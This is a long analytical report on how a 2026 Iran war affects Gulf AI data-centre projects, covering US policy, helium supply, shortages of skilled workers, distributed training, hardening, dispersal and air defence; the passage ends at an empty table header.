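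Trump said that China would otherwise "take all" of the data centres. Domestic politics probably also mattered. Anger over data centres and electricity prices had helped the Democrats in the midterm elections. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that Trump used the same briefing to urge American towns to accept data centres and charge the developers for building there. If towns keep refusing, companies have more reason to build abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* had reported in September that Silicon Valley was looking at moving some of its computing overseas and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE hoped to attract it.

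The threat contradicts the administration's policy. Four months earlier BIS had given eight American companies licence-free access to chips for use in the UAE, and Trump had helped to announce the Abu Dhabi campus. He may make an exception for the campus, particularly as the UAE has promised to match it with investment in the United States. It is also unclear whether a tenant would count as "building" a data centre that Khazna owns.

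A tax would normally need an act of Congress, though the administration could block a foreign project more quickly by refusing export licences for its chips. The size of the tax matters more to investors than the size of most other risks they face in the Gulf, because the tax could easily exceed what they save on electricity. A one-off 5% tax on a $30 billion site would cost $1.5 billion, which is more than such a site might save on electricity in nine years compared with an average American one.

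Opinion in the region was divided. Foreman (2026), in *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook*, sees an added risk for $153 billion of planned projects. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf*, suggests that uncertainty in American policy could help the Gulf's own technology companies compete. These companies might win local customers if American firms held back, but they would still need American chips, and a 5 GW campus needs far more customers than the Gulf can provide.

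### Whether alignment protected the Gulf states

The war made the Gulf's dependence on Washington a question of safety as well as chip supply. CSIS reports that officials and advisers in the region are asking whether siding with the United States protected them or made them targets, and it leans towards the second answer. The UAE went furthest, establishing relations with Israel under the 2020 Abraham Accords and cooperating with its security services. CSIS argues that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely than the UAE because they had kept more distance.

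Iran named American bases and technology companies as its targets, which supports part of this argument. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. Kuwait's power stations took some of the worst hits in the Gulf, and Iranian attacks shut Qatar's main gas complex. Oman had mediated between Washington and Tehran, yet drones reached one of its ports within two days. Keeping some distance may have reduced the number of attacks, but Qatar and Kuwait still bore the cost of the closed strait.

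The opposing argument is that ties to the United States gave the Gulf states the means to defend themselves and a stronger claim on Washington's help. Most of their long-range air defences are American, and US warships escort tankers near Oman. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) argued in July that AI was making the Gulf states partners in the infrastructure of a vital technology, so Washington no longer valued them only for oil, shipping lanes and bases. The pre-war CSIS article similarly predicted that computing would bind the United States to the region as oil had done.

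A major weakness in this argument is that the United States did not consult its Gulf partners before attacking Iran, even though American companies had already agreed to put billions of dollars' worth of chips in the Gulf. Being useful to Washington got the UAE better access to chips, but no say in the decision that exposed those chips to attack.

CSIS expects the Gulf states to seek more independence from Washington without breaking with it, and to keep investing in technology much as before. Its forecast on technology has been right so far. The UAE accepted closer ties with Washington in July, during renewed fighting, because no other supplier could equip its campus. A data centre with Chinese chips and Chinese owners might be a less attractive target for Iran, but OpenAI and Microsoft would be unlikely to rent it.

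### Qatar's helium

Chipmakers also depend on the Gulf, because their factories need helium and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war. Helium conducts heat well and does not react with other materials. Chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers while machines etch circuits into them and to find leaks in vacuum equipment, and for some of these uses nothing else works as well.

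Qatar's helium comes from the same wells as its LNG. The gas contains only a trace of helium, but chilling it to about −162°C liquefies the methane and not the helium, which makes the helium practical to collect. The closure of the Ras Laffan gas complex in early March therefore stopped helium production too. The strait was a further obstacle. Qatar ships helium as a liquid at −269°C in insulated containers, which can hold it for only about six weeks before it warms and the operator has to start venting gas, so a container stuck in the Gulf for longer gradually loses its cargo.

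The helium shortage threatened Nvidia's suppliers. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and South Korean factories make much of the memory used with them. Both Taiwan and South Korea import their helium. Buyers who had relied on Qatar had to use their stocks, recycle more, or compete for supplies from other producers, the largest of which is the United States.

It is unclear how much chip production, if any, was lost as a result. Earlier helium shortages suggest that other users run short before chipmakers do. Qatar's helium plants closed for several weeks during the 2017 blockade, and several producers had breakdowns in 2022. University laboratories had to ration helium or shut down instruments that year, while the large chipmakers mostly kept working. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip, so a chipmaker can outbid a laboratory.

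Some of the helium loss may last for years. The March attacks disabled 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, and if its helium output fell by the same proportion, the world would lose nearly 6% of its pre-war supply until the repairs are finished. That gives Asian chipmakers a reason to buy elsewhere, but it gives Qatar little influence over Washington, because the United States has its own helium and Qatar needs the income from its gas too much to withhold the gas.

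## Skilled workers and the practical limits on deployment

An export licence lets a company import AI chips, but the chips can't be used until someone has installed, connected and tested them in a suitable building. On 12 May 2026, Semafor, an American news site with a Gulf edition, reported that these steps were also holding up the UAE's AI plans. It quoted two executives, one of them anonymously.

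Paul Bloch co-founded DDN, a Californian company that sells storage systems for large groups of AI chips. He said that the right data centres, power, expertise and chips were all hard to get: "It's all of it at once." DDN sells to G42 and works with Nvidia and Aleria, an Emirati company that builds AI systems. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and Aleria's parent company. Through this work, Bloch knows how several large installations are going, but DDN profits when customers worry about more than chips.

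Semafor reported that an unnamed G42 executive said the Iran conflict was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE. The report gave no figures, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it is fairly credible because G42 is trying to recruit these workers and gains nothing by admitting that they are reluctant.

### From delivery to a working cluster

In early May the UAE received a shipment of Nvidia's advanced chips, its first according to Essaid's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*. It usually takes weeks or months to turn such a shipment into a cluster, a group of AI chips that share a fast network and can work on one task.

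The first practical limit is cooling. Nvidia's densest cabinets hold 72 chips and give off too much heat for air alone to remove, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips. The channels in these plates are very narrow, so engineers have to flush debris out of the pipes before connecting a cabinet. They also have to test every joint for leaks and treat the liquid to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. Most older data centres don't have this pipework, which is one reason a company with an empty hall may still be unable to install these cabinets there.

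Technicians then build the network. In a common design for very large clusters, each chip needs about three cables, one to its nearest switch and two between layers of switches. A cluster of 35,000 chips, the number that the US government first approved for G42, would need around 105,000 cables. Chips training a model have to exchange results at every step, so a dirty connector on one cable can slow thousands of chips.

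DDN's storage has to keep up with the chips. A saved copy of a trillion-parameter model during training can take up about 14 terabytes, and a system that writes 100 gigabytes a second needs 140 seconds to store it. If training paused for a save every half hour, the chips would sit idle almost 8% of the time. A system ten times as fast would cut that to less than 1%. Software can let training continue during a save, but someone has to set it up correctly.

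Before handing over the cluster, engineers run it at full load for days to find weak parts, but failures continue afterwards. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate, the 100,000 chips that could fit in Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW would be interrupted about every half hour. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, but specialists had to write that software, and technicians still have to replace broken parts.

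Specialists can do some of this work from abroad, such as tuning the network or tracing a software fault. Workers have to be on site to repair a leaking pipe or swap a cable, so the war's deterrent effect matters most for them.

### The cost of waiting

A cluster can do only as much work as its scarcest part allows. Suppose a company has chips for 100 MW, electricity for 90 MW and liquid-cooled halls for 80 MW, but its technicians have connected and tested only 30 MW. The company can sell only 30 MW of computing, which leaves 70% of its chips idle. An export licence for more chips would only increase the number sitting idle.

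Idle chips are expensive because they lose value whether or not anyone uses them. By Soliman's estimate of construction costs, a 70 MW site with 35,000 chips costs $2.1–3.5 billion, or $35–58 million a month over five years. A team of 100 specialists earning $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, so it would pay for itself by getting the site running four to six weeks sooner. G42 can therefore afford to pay far above the normal rate for people willing to work in a war zone, though it is harder to say whether enough of them will come.

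Equipment is also becoming more expensive. Bloch told Semafor in May that a large data-centre build that cost $100 million five months earlier "probably costs $200 to $250 million today". This is one supplier's rough estimate. Bloch blamed the increase on worldwide competition for resources, which also raises costs for the Gulf's rivals.

DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) reports that the wartime blockades of the Strait of Hormuz delayed deliveries of hardware. Chips are valuable enough to send by air, but transformers, chillers and pumps are heavy and normally travel by sea. If any of this equipment arrives late, the workers hired to install the chips may have to wait.

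### The AI workforce before the war

The UAE was attracting AI workers quickly before the war. Boston Consulting Group's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) counted 208,000 international moves by people with AI skills in the year to August 2025. The UAE drew 6% of them, or about 12,500 people, double its share in 2024. Only the United States and Britain drew more.

BCG defines AI talent broadly, as anyone with a degree and at least one skill from a list that includes data science and Hadoop, an older tool for processing large amounts of data. It reported that moves by such people had risen by 528%, and acknowledged that the figure reflected more people learning AI skills. After revising its method, BCG reported in *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) that moves by AI talent had fallen by 12% in 2025, to 315,000. The totals clearly depend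 on the method, but the UAE did well in both editions, and in the newer one it was close to overtaking Britain for second place.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index ranked the UAE second in the world, behind Luxembourg, for net migration of AI specialists in 2025 relative to workforce size, according to StrongYes, a Gulf business site.

These rankings measure how fast people arrive, so a country can rank highly while its workforce is still small. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) describe the UAE's pool of AI talent as "small but highly skilled" in *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a study of the country for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They cite another Stanford ranking, which put the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for the concentration of AI talent. Google paid for the study, and the UAE's embassy supports the centre that produced it, so the study's criticisms are more convincing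 than its praise.

Expatriates make up 89% of the UAE's population. Ray and colleagues warn that relying on them allows fast growth but creates a long-term risk if they do not stay. Ordinary residence permits add to this risk because they usually depend on a job. Golden Visas were meant to reduce the risk by giving selected foreigners long-term residence without an employer's sponsorship. Alexander reports that the UAE's AI minister planned to attract 100,000 coders and offer them these visas. The Green Visa also lets skilled workers sponsor themselves.

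Gulf governments were also training people already living there. A Saudi scheme to teach AI skills to a million people passed its target within a year, and Microsoft aims to train three million Saudis, about a third of the country's citizen workforce, by 2030. The UAE launched a programme called AI for All with Google in October 2025. Mass training can teach people to use AI at work, but it will not produce many engineers who can run a liquid-cooled cluster.

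The recruitment site GulfTalent studied 118,000 vacancies advertised in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar from January 2022 to June 2026, and estimated that AI features in 3.4% of professional vacancies, according to Fast Company Middle East. Middle East AI News' *AI now features in 1 in 30 new Gulf jobs* reports that about a third of these jobs involve using AI, a third introducing AI systems and a quarter selling them. Fewer than a tenth, or under four in every thousand professional vacancies, involve building or training models. The AI figures might not include pipefitters or network technicians at AI data centres.

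### Hiring since February

The early evidence of a wartime shortage was mostly anecdotal. In the spring Alexander cited technology recruiters who had seen a sharp slump in job listings and applications, and many reports of migrants leaving or thinking about it. He gave no numbers and thought it too soon to judge how long the slump would last. A source told eFinancialCareers that "everyone is desperate to get out", but was talking about bankers. Other recruiters told EnterpriseAM a few weeks into the war that hiring had not frozen and expatriates were not rushing to leave.

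The most consistent measurements come from Cooper Fitch, a recruitment firm that tracks hiring each quarter. The table combines the firm's figures from Khaleej Times' *Jobs in GCC*, Semafor's *UAE companies cut back on hiring as uncertainty over Iran war persists* (2026) and EconoTimes' *UAE Hiring Climbs 4% in Third Quarter as Gulf Job Gains Diverge* (2026).

| Country | January–March 2026 | April–June | July–September |
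|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | +1% | −4% | +4% |
| Saudi Arabia | +0.5% | Rose | +1.5% |
| Oman | No change | Rose | +0.5% |
| Qatar | −1% | Fell | −1% |
| Kuwait | No change | Fell | −2% |
| Bahrain | No change | Fell | −2% |

The second-quarter fall in hiring in the UAE was the country's first in more than four years. Employers had at first cut pay and hours or put staff on unpaid leave, hoping the disruption would be short. By July, a quarter of companies were planning job cuts, according to a survey by the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, cited by Semafor. Hiring rose in the third quarter almost exactly to its level at the start of the year, despite the heavy fighting in July.

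Other figures also show that hiring in the UAE has recovered. An index from the job site Naukrigulf had risen 16% since April, according to TradeArabia's *Hiring in UAE up 16% since April* (2026), although April was a low starting point. LinkedIn data in TradeArabia's *UAE hiring momentum returns after early-2026 volatility* (2026) showed more workers arriving in June, but that was before the ceasefire collapsed in July.

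None of this disproves what the G42 executive said. Cooper Fitch's index covers all kinds of work and counts the firm's own new job activity, not the number of people employed, so it can rise when employers have to replace staff who have left. The strongest growth across the Gulf in the third quarter was in energy, strategy and finance. The National's *UAE and Gulf jobs market sees selective hiring amid war-driven tourism slump* (2026) reported in April that technology hiring had held up, but employers can advertise many AI jobs because they cannot fill them.

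A LinkedIn report in September came closer to measuring whether workers wanted to stay. It found that 91% of professionals in the UAE planned to remain for the next 6 to 12 months, and 66% "definitely" intended to, according to Aletihad's *Majority of UAE professionals plan to pursue career in country* (2026). But the report covered only people still there after six months of war, not those who had left or those who had turned down a job in Abu Dhabi, the group G42 was worried about.

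BCG's figures could eventually settle the question because they count actual moves by people with AI skills. But the June edition stops at the end of 2025, and BCG says it is too early to tell how the war will affect those moves. The measured evidence rules out a lasting collapse in hiring in the UAE, but the evidence for a shortage of AI specialists still comes from what executives and recruiters say.

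### More demand, and efforts to keep workers

Some executives argue that the war has helped the UAE's AI industry. Marc Domenech, a regional vice president at Nvidia, told Essaid that the conflict had made customers more interested in "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls under its own laws. Eric Leandri, Aleria's chief executive, agreed, and Bloch said customers would want several sites that could back one another up. All three sell the equipment or software for such systems, but their argument is plausible because the AWS outages gave banks and governments good reason to reconsider relying on a foreign cloud.

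But higher demand does not increase the supply of engineers. If customers order more local systems, the companies building them will compete for the same technicians, and a system spread over several sites needs staff at each one. Leandri conceded that most of Aleria's work does not need sovereign AI, and said about 60% of its customers are outside the UAE. Aleria's growth would therefore not necessarily show that Abu Dhabi can staff its own data centres.

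Longer visas may help keep people already in the UAE. According to eFinancialCareers, an expatriate in Dubai who loses a job typically has 90 days to find another or leave, which is difficult when employers are cutting back. A Golden Visa removes that deadline and lets holders spend more than six months abroad without losing their residence, so an engineer could leave during fighting and return later. Alexander reports that Sultan Al Qassemi, an Emirati commentator, has proposed offering Golden Visas to more people.

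A visa does little to attract an engineer who thinks Abu Dhabi is unsafe and has offers from Texas or Singapore. Higher pay might persuade some, particularly single people and contractors on short assignments, but employers would have to keep paying it while the danger lasted. Saudi Arabia may find recruitment easier. Hiring there rose in all three quarters, and according to BCG, before the war it kept skilled migrants better than any other major destination, with 2.6 arriving for each one who left.

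Training citizens would reduce the dependence on expatriates, but the programmes would need to teach different skills. Alexander notes that AI agents began to match human coders in early 2026, so 100,000 more coders may be less useful than a few thousand people who can install and repair cooling and network equipment. A technician can learn much of this in a year or two, ideally alongside experienced colleagues at a working site. That would be soon enough for most of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, but the first 200 MW, due in 2026, needs people who already have these skills.

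## Protecting, burying and spreading out data centres

The UAE and the United States planned the Abu Dhabi campus in peacetime, when the main questions were how fast Khazna could build it and where the electricity would come from. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the 5 GW campus the largest such project outside the United States. A single site keeps costs down because the buildings can share substations, pipes, guards and technicians, but it also gives an attacker one target worth well over $100 billion.

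### The revised plan for the Abu Dhabi campus

On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that Emirati officials were revising the country's AI data centre plan because of the war. The full account, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), draws on six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who knew about the discussions. They said the review began soon after Iran first fired on the Gulf states. The number of sources for each detail varies.

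| Reported change | Sources |
|---|---|
| The project will probably become a network of data centres across the UAE, instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres | Four |
| Officials are considering air defences and putting some facilities underground | Apparently the same four |
| The new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | Three |
| The first phase will continue with some added protection, and the rest will probably go to several other places | Two |
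| The most sensitive data, such as military data, may go inside mountains | Two |
| Builders will probably use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | One |

Reuters could not find out how close officials were to settling a new plan, or how the changes would affect costs and completion dates. G42, which leads the project, said work was going ahead as planned and the details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the standards for critical infrastructure. This does not contradict anything in the table. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the UAE's technology ministry did not reply, and SoftBank declined to comment.

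The move to several sites is the best-supported part of the story. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, repeats it but notes that The Next Web had not confirmed it independently. Stan's headline overstates the plan, because the $30 billion is the price of Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first phase, which two of the sources expect to stay where it is. Its first two buildings are now complete, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. The proposal to disperse therefore mainly concerns the other 4 GW. Dubai is also considering putting parts of its new airport underground, according to Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

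Accounts differ on where the first phase is. Alexander tentatively places it in the Khalifa industrial zone. Two people told Reuters it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Neither place is safe, because Iran has attacked the base, and in March its missiles and drones badly damaged an aluminium smelter in the Khalifa zone.

### Walls, concrete and spare equipment

Before the war, operators protected data centres mainly against attacks from the ground. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost said missiles had "not been the top priority" (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Operators worried more about car bombs and intruders, so they installed vehicle barriers, fences, cameras, strong doors and blast-proof windows, none of which stops a drone from diving onto the roof.

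Blast-resistant concrete can help protect data centres from drones. A Shahed's warhead usually weighs around 50 kilograms, and a thick reinforced roof can keep most of the blast and fragments out of the server hall. It would also stop much of the debris that falls after an interception. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around large electrical transformers for the same reasons. A ballistic missile can carry ten times as much explosive and arrives at several times the speed of sound, so an ordinary building with a stronger roof would probably not survive a direct hit.

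The equipment outside the hall is harder to protect. The Lowy Institute lists cooling units, generators and turbines among the exposed parts that data centres need. A 1 GW site has to release about 1 GW of heat, so engineers can't seal its chillers inside a concrete box. They can build walls between the chillers to stop fragments and hang nets or screens above them to set off a drone early, but they have to leave room for air to flow.

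Backup power and cooling help only if the spare equipment stands well away from the main equipment. At Amazon's UAE site, firefighters shut down the generators along with the mains, so a second set of generators beside the first would not have helped. A safer layout would divide a 1 GW site into, say, 20 blocks of 50 MW, each with its own transformers, chillers and generators. One drone might then stop only 5% of the site. But 20 small plants need more spare machines in total than one large plant.

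The best-known estimate of what protection costs comes from Integrated Security Systems (ISS), which told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre. ISS sells ballistic and blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making protection sound affordable. It is also unclear whether the percentage is of the cost of the building alone or of the building and its far more expensive chips.

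*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the American research group Epoch AI, uses a construction price of about $12 million per megawatt of computing, or $12 billion for 1 GW. If the 5 to 7% applies only to construction, protecting 1 GW would cost $600–840 million. If it applies to the full price, which is $30 billion for Stargate UAE, protection would cost $1.5–2.1 billion. The lower range is more plausible, because the cost of a wall doesn't depend on the chips behind it. It would add only 2 to 3% to the price of the whole project, but would still cancel out roughly four to five years of what the site saves on electricity compared with an average American one. Neither range includes air defences.

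### Underground halls and mountain sites

Several metres of earth or rock can stop weapons that a concrete roof cannot. Larry Hall owns Survival Condo, a company in Kansas that sells bunkers, and like ISS he has a commercial interest in the protection he describes. He told Jones that an underground data centre built to withstand a nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of a new one above ground. He expects it to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and says that difficult terrain could make it more expensive in the Middle East.

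Building underground doubles the cost of the building, but it would add little to the total cost of an AI data centre because the chips need little floor space. Suppose each 100-kilowatt cabinet takes up 50 square feet, including its share of the aisles. The cabinets for 200 MW would then need 100,000 square feet. At Hall's prices, those halls would cost $200 million underground and $100 million above ground. The extra $100 million is small compared with the roughly $6 billion that a 200 MW data centre costs with its chips. If pumps and electrical rooms made the space five times as large, building underground would add $500 million, or about 8%.

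The delay may matter more than the price, since American companies came to the Gulf partly because it could supply gigawatts of power quickly. Jones adds that underground sites are harder to maintain and expand. Each time operators replaced their chips, they would have to move hundreds or thousands of heavy cabinets through tunnels or shafts.

Burying the halls protects the chips better than it protects the service. The site still needs cooling equipment above ground to release heat and a substation to bring in electricity, and an attack on either would stop the computers. But the owner could replace the damaged equipment in weeks or months and would not lose billions of dollars' worth of chips. That should interest insurers and lenders, who care more about the value of the site than about a temporary outage.

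The mountain sites would probably be much smaller. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but two of its northern emirates, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, have mountains. The Straits Times points out that the United States, China and Europe already have data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. A mountain tunnel can have far more rock above it than a hall dug into the desert, but every extra megawatt of computers needs more cooling equipment outside. Both emirates are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, and in the spring Iranian drones repeatedly hit oil facilities in Fujairah.

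Storing military data at separate sites would also have a legal advantage. If a Gulf state moved its army's data into a mountain, Iran would have a weaker legal case for attacking the data centre that still held data for banks and hospitals.

Storing copies in other regions would protect data more cheaply than any of this construction, Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones, but the copies would not replace destroyed chips.

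### Training across several sites

Spreading the project across the UAE would limit how much Iran could destroy in one attack. The technical difficulty depends on what the computers are doing, and it is greater for training.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide its training among thousands of chips that have to finish each step together. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, explains that conventional training assumes delays of less than 10 microseconds between chips and links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A signal takes 10 microseconds to travel 2 kilometres through fibre, so two buildings separated by that distance are too far apart to meet the delay limit.

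Engineers get round this by keeping the most time-sensitive traffic inside one building. They mainly use one of two methods to split training between buildings. In data parallelism, each building trains on different data and the buildings combine their results at every step. In pipeline parallelism, each building handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next building.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used data parallelism between buildings to train Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips. Only 11.3% of the traffic in this system crossed between buildings, and 99% of those messages took at most 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

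Longer distances cause more problems. Li and colleagues describe regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where delays can reach several milliseconds and the links carry an eighth or less of what the chips could send. Meta also lost data packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. The best method depends on the model. When Li and colleagues cut the link capacity to a sixteenth, data parallelism was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism for an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model, but pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 "experts", only some of which work on each piece of text.

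Two calculations of how far apart the sites can be seem to conflict. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), who work for the optical fibre maker Corning, simulated 8,192 chips divided between two sites. Distance made almost no difference below 10 kilometres, and they recommend 10 to 100 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long. Epoch AI, however, calculates that 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre could train one model with 10 GW of computing and lose at most 5% of the time.

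The results differ mainly because Corning and Epoch AI assume different intervals between data exchanges. In Corning's simulation, the sites exchange results after each layer of the model, so the delays add up. Epoch AI assumes one large exchange per step. Each step lasts about 5 seconds, so the sites can spend a quarter of a second on the exchange, and a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. This requires links of 6,000 terabits a second. Microsoft has quoted up to 400 terabits a second for its own network, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*.

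A network within the UAE could be much more modest. Sites training a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would exchange 16 terabits of results at each step, which a 400-terabit-per-second link could carry in 0.04 seconds. Three hundred kilometres of fibre would add 1.5 milliseconds. If each step took several seconds, the chips would spend about 1% of their time waiting. At the American prices Epoch AI uses, 500 kilometres of cable would cost about $30 million and the switches about $5 million per site. Ten sites would need less than $100 million of network equipment, in a project that costs at least $150 billion.

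Some companies already train models over longer distances. Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 1,100 kilometres apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States in a year to build such networks, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Lockwood also lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among the models trained on several clusters. Distance is therefore not a serious obstacle in a country as small as the UAE.

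Using several sites does not automatically make training safer, because in ordinary training, losing one site stops all the others until engineers restart from the last saved copy. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement that researchers at Google have tested. Groups of chips train separately and regularly send parts of the model to a coordinating computer, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for groups that have failed.

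This needs about a hundredth of the usual link capacity. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with constant breakdowns, eight such groups did 88% of the useful work they could have done. A conventional system that could also drop failed chips did 58%, and the finished models were about equally good. If Iran destroyed one of eight equal sites, the other seven could in principle carry on at seven-eighths of the speed. But the biggest model tested had 9 billion parameters, while the largest models in existence have trillions. The simulated chips also came back after a delay, whereas chips crushed under a collapsed roof would be lost for good.

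### Inference and the limits of dispersal

Inference is much easier to divide among sites. A copy of a model usually fits in a few cabinets or fewer, so a company can keep copies at every site and send each request to any site with spare capacity. If the UAE had ten equal sites and lost one, the other nine could still serve 90% of peak demand. To serve all of it, the operators would have to keep a tenth of their chips idle in normal times. Much of the project's computing may be inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

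Dispersal would still leave large targets. If the UAE divided 5 GW among ten sites, each would be worth $15–25 billion at Soliman's estimate of $30–50 billion per gigawatt. Keeping every site below $1 billion would take 150 to 250 sites. Each would need guards, spare parts and technicians, and the UAE was already struggling to find enough skilled workers for a few large sites. All would be within range of the same weapons, as Amazon's availability zones were.

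Smaller sites can also be easier to connect to the grid, an advantage unrelated to Iran. Epoch AI notes that American utilities often prefer several moderate customers to one enormous one, and that requests to connect more than 200 MW can take over 55 months. Gulf grids have a similar difficulty in delivering gigawatts to one place. Nagraj reports that the campus's developer is about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, so the UAE already has some experience of building AI data centres elsewhere in the country.

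### Air defence

The UAE already had strong air defences when the war began. By 2 March, the third day, its defence ministry had detected 689 Iranian drones and shot down 645, or 94%. It had also tracked 174 ballistic missiles and destroyed 161 of them, and the other 13 fell into the sea. By 10 May the totals had reached 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones. A month later the Gulf Cooperation Council's top official said its members had together intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026).

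The later totals can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they count only the weapons that the defences "dealt with". The ministry uses that term in *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026), Emarat Al Youm's report on an attack on 4 May that moderately injured three people.

Even a 94% interception rate leaves a fixed site exposed. If Iran sent 20 drones at one data centre and each had an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be 1 − 0.94^20, or 71%. With a 99% interception rate, it would be 18%. The real chance could be lower, because defenders may ignore drones heading for empty desert and concentrate on the rest. It could be higher, because a large attack can overwhelm the defences around one site.

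An attacker can also try again, because a data centre cannot move. Pavithran reports in *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats* that attacks on the UAE resumed on 12 July. In *UAE Defence Ministry*, Pavithran reports that Iran fired two ballistic missiles at shipping in August and that both fell into the sea. Falling fragments from successful interceptions can also cause damage, as they did at the Habshan gas plant.

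Interceptors are expensive and slow to make. Defenders often fire two at each ballistic missile, so 551 missiles could have used up about 1,100 interceptors. The newest Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, and Lockheed Martin made only about 600 in 2025 for all its customers. The UAE also has other American, South Korean and Israeli systems, which reduces its dependence on any one factory. A Shahed may cost $20,000 to $50,000, so defenders need cheaper ways to shoot it down, such as guns or small interceptor drones. Jamming is cheaper still and can block satellite navigation, but a drone can use its own motion sensors to keep flying towards fixed coordinates. It does not need to be very accurate to hit a large data centre.

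ORF Middle East points out that the largest data centres cover more than 7 million square feet (65 hectares), which makes them difficult to protect continuously from above. Guns and other short-range defences reach only a few kilometres. One group could cover much of a 26-square-kilometre campus, about 5 kilometres across, but ten separate sites would need ten groups. Spreading out data centres therefore reduces the loss from each hit but makes air defence more expensive.

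Jesse Marks, whose Substack post Jones quotes, argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. Marks thinks the important question is whether governments will extend those defences to data centres. They probably should, but the war has also shown the limits of those defences, since Iran damaged gas, power and desalination plants in several Gulf states.

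### Building somewhere else

Distance from Iran gives defenders more time. Abu Dhabi is roughly 250 kilometres from the Iranian coast, which a Shahed drone can cover in under an hour and a half. Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast is at least 1,200 kilometres from Iran, so a Shahed would need more than six hours to get there, and Iran's short-range missiles could not reach it. Longer-range ballistic missiles could still arrive in about ten minutes.

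The southern part of the Red Sea coast is much closer to Yemen's Houthis than to Iran. A data centre on the coast could reach Europe through the cables that run north to Egypt, but its links to Asia would depend on the more vulnerable cables in the southern Red Sea. American chips are also harder to get in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE.

Oman's main ports are outside the Strait of Hormuz, so ships can deliver transformers and chillers without passing through it, and cables can reach Asia directly. Southern Oman is also several hundred kilometres farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is. But drones reached Oman too, and its power system is much smaller than the UAE's, so a gigawatt of new demand would be harder to supply. Omani companies would also need American licences for the chips.

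Data centres in the United States or Europe would avoid nearly all of the danger from Iran, and Gulf investors were already funding some before the war. Alexander reports that the Dubai property developer Damac had committed at least $20 billion to 2 GW of American data centres, and that ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state investor, planned to invest up to $12.5 billion in power for such sites. Data centres abroad can earn money for the Gulf, but they don't use its gas or sunlight, and they can't hold data that must stay in its home country.

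Foreign cloud companies can combine these choices. Winston Ma, the New York University professor who warned of empty servers in the Gulf, told Fattah and colleagues that hyperscalers would most likely "hedge their global map" of data centres. A company could, for example, rent inference capacity in Abu Dhabi and keep enough spare capacity in Europe or Asia to take over if the site failed. It would have to pay for more spare capacity with each megawatt it rented in the Gulf, which would give it a reason to rent less.

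## The projects, country by country

Few of the Gulf's large AI projects had a firm completion date when the war began, so it is often hard to say how late they are. The table compares each plan as it stood just before 28 February 2026 with the latest reports, which run to 8 December. Some entries overlap. For example, the sites for xAI and Amazon probably count towards Humain's national target.

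| Project | Owner | Promised capacity | Promised date before the war | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
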